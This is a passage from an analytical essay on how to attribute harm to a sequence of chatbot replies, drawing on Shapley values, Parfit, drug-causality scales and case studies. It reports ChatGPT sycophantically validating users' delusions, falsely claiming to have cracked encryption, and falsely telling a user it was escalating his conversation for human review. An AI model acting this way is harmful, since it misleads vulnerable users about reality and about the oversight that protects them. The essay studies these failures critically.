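The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, solves the different problem of dividing what a group of players has earned together. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) explains that it averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are replies, and in each order the twelfth reply to join brings about the harm and gets all the credit. Each reply comes twelfth in one fifteenth of the orders, so each gets 1/15 of the credit.

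The table also shows what happens if the user receives exactly twelve supporting replies, or thirty (author's calculations):

| Account | Question it answers | 12 replies | 15 replies | 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Would removing this reply alone have prevented the harm? | Yes | No | No |
| NESS | Was this reply needed in some set that was enough for the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
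| Degree of responsibility | How close was this reply to being decisive? | 1 | 1/4 | 1/19 |
| Shapley value | What share of the harm does this reply get? | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1/30 |

A reply's degree of responsibility (1/4) and its Shapley value (1/15) don't conflict, because only Shapley values are shares that sum to the whole. The fifteen degrees of responsibility sum to 3.75. Both numbers fall as the chatbot encourages the user more, so a developer could make every reply look less important by adding encouragement. Neither number can therefore measure how harmful the whole conversation was.

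Shapley shares also depend on what counts as a player. Suppose the user's wish to carry out the plan was also necessary, and the analyst adds it as a sixteenth player. It then gets 1/4 of the harm and each reply gets 1/20 (author's calculation), although the conversation is the same. A claim that the chatbot was "75% responsible" on this basis would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of what to include.

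A share of causation is also a poor guide to decisions. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. If all five go to the miners, each one's share is twenty lives, which seems better than ten. But the fifth person adds nothing, and ten people die needlessly. Similarly, a developer who could neutralise only one of the fifteen replies would prevent no harm, however large that reply's share.

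People's intuitions seem closer to the degree of responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews an experiment in which people judged individual members of a group that had performed a task together. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than a simple counterfactual model. Because the participants were judging other people, the result may not carry over to fifteen replies from one chatbot.

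Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what an agent knew beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Now suppose a developer expected fifteen supporting replies and thought the user's limit was equally likely to be twelve, fifteen or far higher. Each reply's degree of blame would be the average of 1/4, 1 and 0, or about 0.42 (author's calculation). Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the available alternatives, so a degree of blame doesn't show whether anyone behaved badly.

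### Missing warnings

A reply's lack of a warning can be a but-for cause of harm even when its encouragement is not. Wright explains in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* that an absence usually contributes to a result because something that would have prevented the result never started. Suppose one clear warning in any of the fifteen replies would have stopped the user. The harm then required all fifteen replies to lack a warning, so each missing warning passes the but-for test.

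If the user would have ignored one warning but heeded a second, adding a warning to any single reply would again change nothing, and each omission's degree of responsibility would be 1/2. An experiment that inserted one warning at a time would wrongly suggest that warnings don't work.

### When early replies shape later ones

The example so far treats the replies as interchangeable and assumes that the user acts only after the last one. If the harm instead occurs as soon as she reads the twelfth supporting reply, the last three come too late to contribute. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if hers had missed, but only Suzy's throw caused it to break. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives this answer only if the model records whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly,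 a model of the conversation has to record when the harm occurred, or the last three replies will count as causes.

Replies also differ in their effects. In the earlier two-reply example, the probability of harm was 8% if neither reply validated the user's fear, 14% if only the first did, 16% if only the second did and 28% if both did. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which an analyst can add validation to the replies:

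| Order in which the analyst adds validation | Added by first reply | Added by second reply |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, then second | 14 − 8 = 6 | 28 − 14 = 14 |
| Second reply, then first | 28 − 16 = 12 | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| Shapley value (average) | 9 | 11 |

Six points of the increase occur only when both replies validate the fear. The Shapley value assigns three of these points to each reply, but this equal split is a fairness convention that a trial could not establish.

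The table shows the orders in which an analyst could add the replies, but in a real conversation the first reply always comes first. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) introduces a variant that can be restricted to orders consistent with known causes and effects. It drops the symmetry requirement, which gives identical shares to players with identical contributions. In the two-reply example, this restriction leaves only the top row, so the shares are 6 and 14. For the fifteen replies, the variant assigns all the harm to the twelfth, although all fifteen are equally encouraging.

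That result shows where the total crossed the threshold, which is useful for deciding when a safeguard should have intervened, but it is hard to accept as an account of what each reply contributed. Analysts can also weight the orders differently. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) notes that they may prefer to assign the shared part either to root causes or to immediate ones. Counting backwards from the end of the conversation would give the first reply 12 points and the second 8. In the example with fifteen replies, it would assign all the blame to the fourth.

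Both asymmetric Shapley values and a related method, causal Shapley values, require the analyst to supply the causal order, as the documentation for the software package *shapr* (2025) explains. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that asymmetric values behave inconsistently when one factor works through another. This problem arises when an analyst reasons backwards from effects to a cause, for example from a user's messages to an illness she already had, but not when the analyst reasons forwards from replies to harm.

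A deeper problem is that all these shares assume the analyst can switch the second reply on or off independently of the first. In the example, the second reply validates distressed users more often than calm ones (75% against 25%), so validation in the first reply raises the chance of validation in the second from 35% to 55%. If the conversation then continues naturally, validation in the first reply raises harm from 12% to 23.5%. If the second reply is also made to validate the fear, harm rises to 28%.

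By this method, the first reply adds 11.5 points and the second adds 4.5, whereas the chronological order gave them 6 and 14 (author's calculations). The totals differ because the new comparison starts from a normal conversation, while the chronological one started from a conversation in which the second reply never validates. Both calculations are correct. The first reply adds more in the new one because the rest of the conversation is free to follow from it, whereas the chronological calculation blocks what it leads to.

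### Contributions too small to notice

The fifteen replies had a definite threshold, but sometimes no single reply makes a difference that the user or anyone else could notice, even though the conversation as a whole changes a great deal. In Parfit's best-known example, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that imperceptibly increases the current on the machines of all thousand victims. Together they cause severe pain, but each can say that no victim would have felt any difference without him. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts very wrongly.

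Parfit argues that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in that set. Someone whose act made no difference can deny that it was one of the acts that did the harm. Parfit suggested that the group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. But changing any four of the fifteen replies would have prevented the harm, so there are 1,365 equally small groups (author's calculation). Parfit saw that his rule needed more work for cases like this, and Nefsky reports that he later conceded that his attempts to define the group had failed.

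Christopher Kutz, whose view Nefsky discusses, counts people as a group acting together if each intends to do her part in a shared project. This definition covers the torturers but not people who pollute independently. It fits a chatbot badly because people dispute whether language models have intentions.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, disputes the claim that an act makes no difference when removing it alone would change nothing. He thinks many of the supposed examples involve a hidden trigger. In one example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. If customers buy 67 in a day, removing any one purchase changes nothing, because 66 sales would also have led to two new crates. But a customer seldom knows the day's total. From her perspective, her purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so its expected harm is one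 chicken's suffering.

The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with many users. Suppose their limits are spread evenly from one supporting reply to thirty, and each user receives fifteen, so half of them come to harm. Removing one reply from every conversation would save only the users whose limit was exactly fifteen, or one in thirty. The expected effect of each reply is therefore one-thirtieth, and the effects of all fifteen add up to one half, which is the whole harm (author's calculation). A reply that made no difference to one user can therefore belong to a type of reply that harms others.

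The total comes out neatly only if users' limits are evenly spread. If nearly all users have a limit of about twelve and receive fifteen supporting replies, removing one saves almost nobody. Kagan accepts the same point in the chicken case, where a customer who knows for certain that she is one of 67 buyers causes no expected harm.

Kagan also argues that a series can't have a perceptible total effect if every step is imperceptible. If we ask the victim after each increase whether he is in pain, he will say no at the start and yes at the end. His answer must change at some step, and Kagan concludes that he noticed a difference there. One weakness is that this assumes a new answer always reflects a new feeling. "In pain" is vague, and someone close to the borderline might answer yes one moment and no the next while feeling the same.

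Philosophers disagree about whether Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan refutes his approach. *What Is the Point of Helping?* calls the approach untenable for the reasons she gave. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that she found serious shortcomings in the argument but says she did not show its conclusion to be false. The office manager's resignation is more like the chicken purchases, since she either handed in the letter or didn't, while a gradual loss of trust in her husband would be more like the torturers' case.

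Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. On this account, a causal contribution helps only if it makes progress towards the outcome rather than being superfluous. A reply that supports resigning might help to bring about a user's resignation while she is still undecided, but not after she has handed in her letter. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, objects that this account does not meet Nefsky's own conditions for a solution.

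### Judging the policy that produced the replies

Nefsky's question about membership is much easier to answer for a chatbot. A single policy can produce every reply in the conversation, so nobody has to identify a shared intention or a smallest group. If another policy would have given the user fewer than twelve supporting replies, the harm depended on the policy, even though it didn't depend on any single reply. A developer can therefore reject a harmful policy without first finding a reply that was at fault.

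Parfit's book describes the Bad Old Days before the Harmless Torturers, when each torturer had one victim and turned that victim's switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but Parfit can condemn each torturer for the total effect of his turns because he made all of them. A chatbot's replies to one user closely resemble the thousand turns, although a torturer knows what he is doing and a developer may not.

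Changing a chatbot's policy can matter much more than changing a single reply. Suppose a user gives the chatbot twenty openings for encouragement, and it encourages her at each one with an independent probability of 75%. She receives fifteen encouraging replies on average, and the chance of at least twelve is 96%. Making one chosen reply neutral lowers that chance to 92%, while reducing the rate of encouragement to 50% lowers it from 96% to 25% (author's calculations).

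The calculation assumes that the user doesn't react to the new policy. If she wants reassurance and keeps asking until she creates thirty openings, the chance of at least twelve supporting replies rises again, to 90%. A replay with fixed user messages would not show this increase.

Other objections limit the argument without defeating it. Fresh and Shin point out that people's own statements can shape what they later believe, so part of the office manager's confidence may have come from writing about her plan. A policy can be a but-for cause of the harm without being the only one. The same policy may also benefit others, since fifteen encouraging replies could help an anxious student get through an exam. A developer has to weigh such benefits against the harm.

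Overdetermination can also arise between policies. Suppose the user consulted chatbots from two companies, and each gave her fifteen supporting replies. Replacing either policy alone would have changed nothing. In a similar case from Parfit, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit concludes that both act wrongly because together they kill him, but the argument from a single policy can't explain why both act wrongly. A similar problem could arise if friends or an online forum gave the user enough encouragement to act without any chatbot.

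The most practical objection is that evaluating a policy as a whole doesn't tell the developer what to change. In Fresh and Shin's framework, a policy can include a general prompt, fixed responses for particular moments, the model's fine-tuning, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. A trial may show that one policy causes more harm than another without showing which of these differences caused the extra harm.

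Testing one component at a time may not reveal the cause of the harm. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be warm and to support the user's goals, and either instruction alone is enough to produce twelve encouraging replies. Removing only one changes nothing, so the developer might keep both, although removing them together would have prevented the harm. The developer would have to test all four combinations of the instructions to discover this. Ten components would make 1,024 combinations, far too many to try in long trials with people, so the developer would have to narrow them down with simulated users first.

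It can be similarly hard to tell when a policy should stop encouraging someone. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a person accepts money for each imperceptible and irreversible increase in an electric current and ends up in agony. One person makes every choice, yet no particular step seems to be the one to refuse. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, disputes the claim that such cases require a radical revision of the theory of rational choice. Either way, having a single decision-maker doesn't by itself show where to stop.

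A developer can still set a stopping point without claiming that it is the only correct one. For example, it could require the chatbot to return to an unanswered question about demand after five encouraging replies, and test that limit against limits of three and eight. The test would show which limit worked best on average, even if nobody could say why the sixth encouraging reply was worse than the fifth.

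## How can a reviewer tell whether a conversation harmed a particular person?

Trials measure average effects, but a family, a doctor or a court wants to know whether a conversation harmed one person. Lawyers and epidemiologists therefore distinguish general causation (whether conversations of this kind can produce this kind of harm) from specific causation (whether this conversation produced it in this person). Even if chatbots can cause delusions, a particular user's delusion may have another cause.

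The evidence for general causation, meaning that chatbots can cause a given harm at all, is stronger for some harms than for others. Costello and colleagues found in experiments on conspiracy theories that chatbots can strengthen false beliefs. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on psychosis, and doing so would be unethical. According to UCSF, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre has seen a handful of patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use, and he prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open, to "AI psychosis".

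A trial can set a lower limit on the probability that a particular person's harm was caused by the replies being tested. In the earlier two-reply example, validation raised the share of users harmed from 8% to 28%, so it caused the harm in at least 20 of every 28 harmed users, or 71% (author's calculation). In Kirk and colleagues' trial, there were roughly six cases of dependency where there would otherwise have been five, so the lower limit is only about one in six.

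These limits apply to a harmed user picked at random. If the reviewer learns that this user had gone three nights without sleep, the probability changes, but the trial doesn't show by how much. The reviewer has to get the rest of the evidence from the case itself.

### Scales for suspected drug reactions

Doctors have the same difficulty when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. According to *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011), the most widely used tools for such cases are the Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC system, which comes from a World Health Organization centre in Uppsala.

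The WHO-UMC system judges causality mainly by an event's timing and whether something else could explain it. According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a link is "unlikely" if the timing makes it improbable, "possible" if the timing fits but something else could also explain the event, and "probable" if the timing fits and no disease or other drug explains the event.

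The Naranjo scale has ten questions, each worth a fixed number of points. "Don't know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Difficulty when the suspect is a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 | For psychosis, there are mostly individual cases |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | The user may have brought the idea to the chat |
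| Did it improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 | A belief can outlast the conversation |
| Did it return when the patient resumed the drug? | +2 | −1 | The model may have changed, and a deliberate test would be unethical |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | Users in crisis often have several |
| Did it also appear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No chatbot is an agreed placebo |
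| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | Distress can also increase use |
| Had the patient reacted to similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | Few users have a comparable history |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | It can confirm an illness without showing its cause |

A total of 9 or more makes the link "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". According to *A pharmacovigilance study on patients of bronchial asthma in a teaching hospital*, a definite reaction must improve when the patient stops the drug and reappear when she takes it again.

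Even for drugs, reviewers often can't answer the Naranjo scale's questions. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, examined 1,676 reactions in children and found that for four of the ten questions the answer was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. In *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, a report on eye inflammation, every patient scored 2. Each got two points because the inflammation followed the vaccine and one for objective evidence, and lost one because other causes were possible. Almost any psychosis that doctors confirmed after someone had used a chatbot would also score 2, which counts as "possible".

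The scale also assesses one drug at a time and ignores interactions, as *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* points out. That is a serious drawback if a chatbot is dangerous mainly to people who haven't slept, because the harm then depends on the combination of the two.

Stopping and resuming use can also mislead a reviewer. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose mood worsened when doctors increased the dose again after a two-week break. About a quarter of the earlier exposure was still in the patient's body, so the doctors treated the result as supportive rather than confirmatory. The effects of earlier chatbot conversations can also persist, in the user's beliefs and in notes saved to memory, so someone who returns after a month away may not be starting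 afresh.

### Psychological autopsy and accident analysis

After a suicide, investigators can reconstruct the person's state of mind through a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives, friends and clinicians and read medical records and private messages. Researchers in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help a coroner classify unclear deaths. Later studies added comparison groups, such as people of similar age who were still alive or had died in accidents.

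The method depends on informants who already know the outcome and may be looking for an explanation. A chat log helps because the person wrote it at the time, but people may tell a chatbot things they hide from their families, or tell their families things they hide from a chatbot. The method can also establish that someone was already at risk without showing what effect the chatbot had. OpenAI has argued that the chat history of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited his statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. Such a history makes it more likely that a person would have died anyway, but someone at high risk may also be especially sensitive to what a chatbot says. A reviewer would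 need to know whether the person's condition changed after they began using the chatbot heavily.

Accident analysis starts from the system around the person. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) for accidents in which blaming the last operator explains little. Investigators first establish what happened and which hazards the system should have controlled. They then identify who or what should have controlled each hazard, including managers and regulators, and ask why each control failed and why people's decisions made sense to them at the time. Finally, they look for problems that affected several controls at once, such as poor communication, and recommend changes.

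For a chatbot, the controls include the model's training, the classifiers that monitor conversations and the staff who answer complaints. CAST therefore suits harm that no single reply explains. But it needs access to the company's internal records and staff, and it is designed to prevent future harm. It could find weak controls at almost any developer without showing that stronger ones would have protected the particular user.

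### Allan Brooks

Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about three weeks of May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. His case is unusually well documented. He gave the *New York Times* his entire chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* is a syndicated copy of its investigation. He later sued OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) reproduces some of the messages with their dates. The complaint presents one side's allegations, but the two sources largely agree on the sequence:

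| Date in 2025 | In the chat with ChatGPT | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May, afternoon | Brooks asks about pi and gets an ordinary answer | His son has shown him a video about pi |
| 6 May, midnight | He asks whether he sounds delusional, and ChatGPT says "not even remotely crazy" | |
| First week | ChatGPT recommends a paid subscription, and he names the chatbot Lawrence | He starts paying $20 a month |
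| 13 May | He asks whether it is role-playing, and ChatGPT denies it and says he has cracked encryption keys | |
| Later in May | ChatGPT drafts warnings about the danger to cybersecurity | He contacts security agencies in Canada and the United States |
| 19 May | ChatGPT tells him that he is neither manic nor delusional | His brother has suggested that he is manic |
| By 24 May | ChatGPT agrees that none of it was real | Google's chatbot Gemini has told him the discovery is almost certainly false |
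| July | | He begins seeing a therapist |

Both sources give the episode's length as 21 days and 300 hours. But a message dated 24 May, 18 days after the question about pi, already refers to the belief as over, so the 21 days probably include some of the aftermath. Three hundred hours in 21 days would also average more than 14 hours a day, and the article doesn't explain how the reporters counted them. A reviewer would want the original timestamps to check both figures.

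Jared Moore, who led the study of the 19 harmed users' logs, read parts of the transcript. "It's never that disturbing, the transcript itself," he told the reporters, although he thought the psychological harm was clear. Some replies are still easy to fault on their own. The chatbot told a man who had barely slept for days that he was not manic, which it couldn't know, and it claimed to have cracked encryption when it had not.

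Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an analysis of the chats in October 2025. The complaint reproduces his results from applying OpenAI's own classifiers to more than 200 ChatGPT messages in one conversation. The classifiers flagged 83.2% of the messages for excessive validation, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, and this one contains only about 4% of the more than 5,000 exchanges that the reporters analysed. A reviewer can't infer the effect of ChatGPT's behaviour from these percentages without results for similar users who came to no harm.

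They are more informative about the controls. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler said OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. When Brooks complained, OpenAI's support staff mostly sent generic replies, including advice about personalisation settings. ChatGPT had told him that it was escalating the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. In CAST's terms, the case involves a monitoring control that wasn't connected, a complaints process that didn't recognise an emergency, and a chatbot that led the user to believe both were working.

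ChatGPT's false claim is also a reason to disregard its confession. After Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT wrote that it had reinforced a narrative and created a feedback loop. The complaint presents this as an acknowledgement by the chatbot and OpenAI. But a chatbot that agrees with its user will also agree with the user's accusations, and a language model has no reliable record of why it wrote its earlier replies. The confession may be correct, but a reviewer needs other evidence.

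The way the belief ended is better evidence. Brooks had asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. The experts he wrote to didn't reply, so he described the discovery to Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it conceded. His belief ended without medication or a hospital stay. This is more consistent with a mistaken belief sustained by one trusted source than with a psychotic illness, in which delusions don't usually yield to a single contrary opinion.

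Other explanations remain possible, including cannabis, which Brooks used regularly and used more as the conversation became stressful. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the conversation and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She considered the cannabis significant because it can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without such problems, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan had seen only the chats, and the therapist met Brooks after the belief had ended, so neither examined him during the episode.

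Brooks's best friend, Louis, answered an early screenshot with "You might be onto something!" and was gradually drawn in himself. His encouragement may have helped sustain Brooks's belief. Louis's own involvement also counts against the idea that only someone in Brooks's mental state could have found the story convincing.

The reporters also gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and had each model write the next reply. Wherever the excerpt came from in the conversation, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, for example, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Yet Gemini had rejected the same theory when Brooks described it in a new chat. This suggests that the accumulated history mattered more than which company had built the model. The comparison isn't exact, because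 Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini. It also doesn't show whether Claude or Gemini would have led him to the same beliefs from a question about pi.

### The patient who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, "Ms. A", who had never been psychotic or manic. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She worked in medicine and understood how language models function.

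After 36 hours without sleep while on call, a woman began using GPT-4o. Besides everyday questions, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI copy of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy." Several hours later, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother.

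Her delusions disappeared with treatment, and she went home after seven days. Three months later they returned, along with a belief that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three more days in hospital and recovered again. On a drug scale, improvement after stopping and a relapse after resuming would be strong evidence, but too much else changed at the same time:

| | First episode | Recovery | Before the relapse |
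|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, through the night | Use in hospital not stated | GPT-5, in long conversations |
| Sleep | 36 hours without it, then another sleepless night | A sedative when needed | Little, because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Paused | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Reduced | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic medicine | None | Cariprazine, after two others | Stopped |

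Every row except the first contains an explanation that doesn't require a chatbot. Stimulants can cause psychosis. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and her doctors had not ruled out that diagnosis. Stopping the antipsychotic could by itself explain a relapse.

The Naranjo scale doesn't separate these causes. If we assume that she stopped using ChatGPT in hospital and count both her recovery and her relapse as evidence that it was a cause, ChatGPT scores 5, or "probable". Methylphenidate gets the same points plus one for earlier reports of psychosis, so it scores 6, also "probable". If we don't count the recovery and relapse, ChatGPT scores 2, the same as the vaccines (author's scoring).

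It is not even clear whether the belief or the chatbot's encouragement came first. She seems to have included the idea that she was supposed to find her brother in her early requests, before the encouraging replies. She had also long been prone to what she called "magical thinking". If the belief was already forming because she hadn't slept, the chatbot may have added to it rather than started it.

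Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that Ms. A's second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". This supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they concluded from the chat logs before her first admission that ChatGPT had clearly helped her delusions to form, unlike a television that merely features in a patient's delusion. The relapse doesn't refute this, because a belief that GPT-4o had helped to build in the first episode could have returned in the second without further help.

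A chatbot can contribute to a person's illness without being the only cause, so it is more useful to ask separately whether it started the illness, shaped what the patient believed, made the illness worse or delayed treatment. The answers can differ. In Live Science's *A woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, thought the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause, which is probably right. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) attribute a man's manic episode to drugs but report that a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

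### A procedure for reviewing a case

Published frameworks for AI incidents cover part of what a reviewer needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into three groups. System factors are features of the AI that stay the same across uses, such as its training and system prompt. Contextual factors are specific to the situation, such as the user's request and the information available. "Cognitive errors" are visible failures by the AI to notice, understand, decide or act, though the term doesn't imply that the AI thinks like a person.

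The framework's example of a system factor is the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says it withdrew the update before Brooks asked about pi, so a reviewer would need the exact model version to know whether any of those changes were still in place.

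Ezell and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that use software tools, and their framework doesn't say how to establish that a person changed. Combined with the lessons of the two cases, it suggests the following procedure:

1. Preserve the full record. This means every session with its timestamps, including regenerated replies, and the saved memory with the date of each change. The developer should supply the exact model version, system prompt, settings and any classifier alarms.
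2. Date the changes in the person from evidence outside the chat, before reading the chatbot's replies. Messages to friends, work and bank records, prescriptions and sleep data can show what changed and when.
3. Mark the points where a different reply was available, and write that reply. To limit hindsight bias, the people doing this shouldn't know the outcome. They should also mark places where a warning was missing.
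4. List the rival explanations and what each one predicts, then look for evidence that would distinguish them.
5. Replay the history several times on the original model and on others. Also describe the situation to each model in a new session, to separate the effect of the history from that of the model.
6. Grade each causal claim separately, and say what evidence would change the grade.

For the office manager, outside evidence could be more informative than the transcript. If she had drafted a resignation letter months before she mentioned meals to the chatbot, the conversation probably affected only the timing. If her emails show that she was asking for extra shifts until the day of the forecast, the case against the chatbot is stronger. Her husband may remember when she stopped talking about a trial and started talking about leaving, but knowing how it ended may have changed his memory,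 so a dated message he sent at the time is better evidence.

If the chatbot's memory of the first session recorded only that she was planning a business, the reviewer can replay the second session with an added note that nobody has checked demand. A different reply would show that the missing fact affected what the chatbot said, but not that she would have stayed in her job.

Some replays will be impossible because the developer has withdrawn the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that after serious incidents, developers give investigators secure access to the same version of the model in the same environment. The newspaper's test of Claude and Gemini was useful, but the reporters didn't describe rerunning ChatGPT itself. Without a rerun, nobody can tell how much its replies to Brooks would have varied by chance.

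At least two reviewers should grade independently, although they can agree and still be wrong. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a Vanderbilt study of patient records, reports that raters agreed 86.1% of the time on how to classify patients. They had read the same clinical notes, so any mistake in the notes could have misled them all.

The words of the drug scales can serve as grades without the points. "Possible" would mean that the timing fits but a rival explanation does equally well, and "probable" that the evidence favours the chatbot over its rivals. "Near certain" would require direct evidence that leaves little room for another explanation. The published evidence on the two cases supports these grades, in the author's judgement:

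| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT supplied much of the content of Brooks's belief | Near certain | The transcript records it naming the theory and inventing results |
| Brooks would not have held the belief without ChatGPT | Probable | It grew out of the chat and collapsed after a contrary opinion |
| ChatGPT shaped Ms. A's first delusions | Probable | The logs show elaboration and reassurance, but the idea seems to have been hers |
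| ChatGPT set off Ms. A's first psychosis | Possible | Sleep loss and medication explain it about as well |
| ChatGPT set off her relapse | Possible, weakly | She had stopped her antipsychotic, and GPT-5 gave little encouragement |

A reviewer's grade for the belief doesn't also cover the losses that followed. Brooks says that he is on disability leave and that the episode destroyed his working year, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*. To link those losses to the conversation, a reviewer would need employment and medical records from before and after May 2025.

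### What incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain enough information for such a review. Ezell and colleagues found in August 2025 that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor took their cases from news articles, while other databases relied on public information or voluntary reports. Entries typically classify an incident by sector, type of harm and whether it occurred during development or use. They lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that would help identify a cause.

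The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury to someone's health or damage to property. A conversation that lasts for weeks can count as a series of events. It is less clear whether the definition covers the office manager's resignation and lost savings, which newspapers are unlikely to report anyway. A database built from news will therefore contain mostly dramatic cases, usually with obviously bad replies, and miss many ordinary ones.

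Developers hold much better records, but only for a limited time. In May 2025, Anthropic stored organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The office manager's conversation broke no rules, and she didn't know it had harmed her until the summer. By then, a log with a 30-day limit would be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more severe, and their example is help with financial decisions.

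Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked them to describe the chain of events and analyse its root causes, including the outputs that led to the incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what information to base it on. A report that listed only the outputs that looked dangerous would omit the harmless-looking replies that can add up to harm.

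## Who is held responsible for a harmful course of conversation?

Some laws already make a pattern of behaviour unlawful even if no single act in it would be. Two close parallels to a harmful conversation are the American claim of a hostile work environment and the English offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. Both show what a rule about a whole course of conduct has to define, though neither was designed for chatbots.

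### Wrongs that consist of many acts

Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the American railway company Amtrak, complained of years of racial harassment. He had 300 days to file a charge after an unlawful practice "occurred", and many of the incidents were older than that. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that each discrete act, such as a dismissal or a refused promotion, has its own deadline. A hostile work environment, by contrast, consists of repeated incidents that may not be unlawful individually. Together they form a single unlawful practice, so a court can consider all of them as long as one falls within the deadline.

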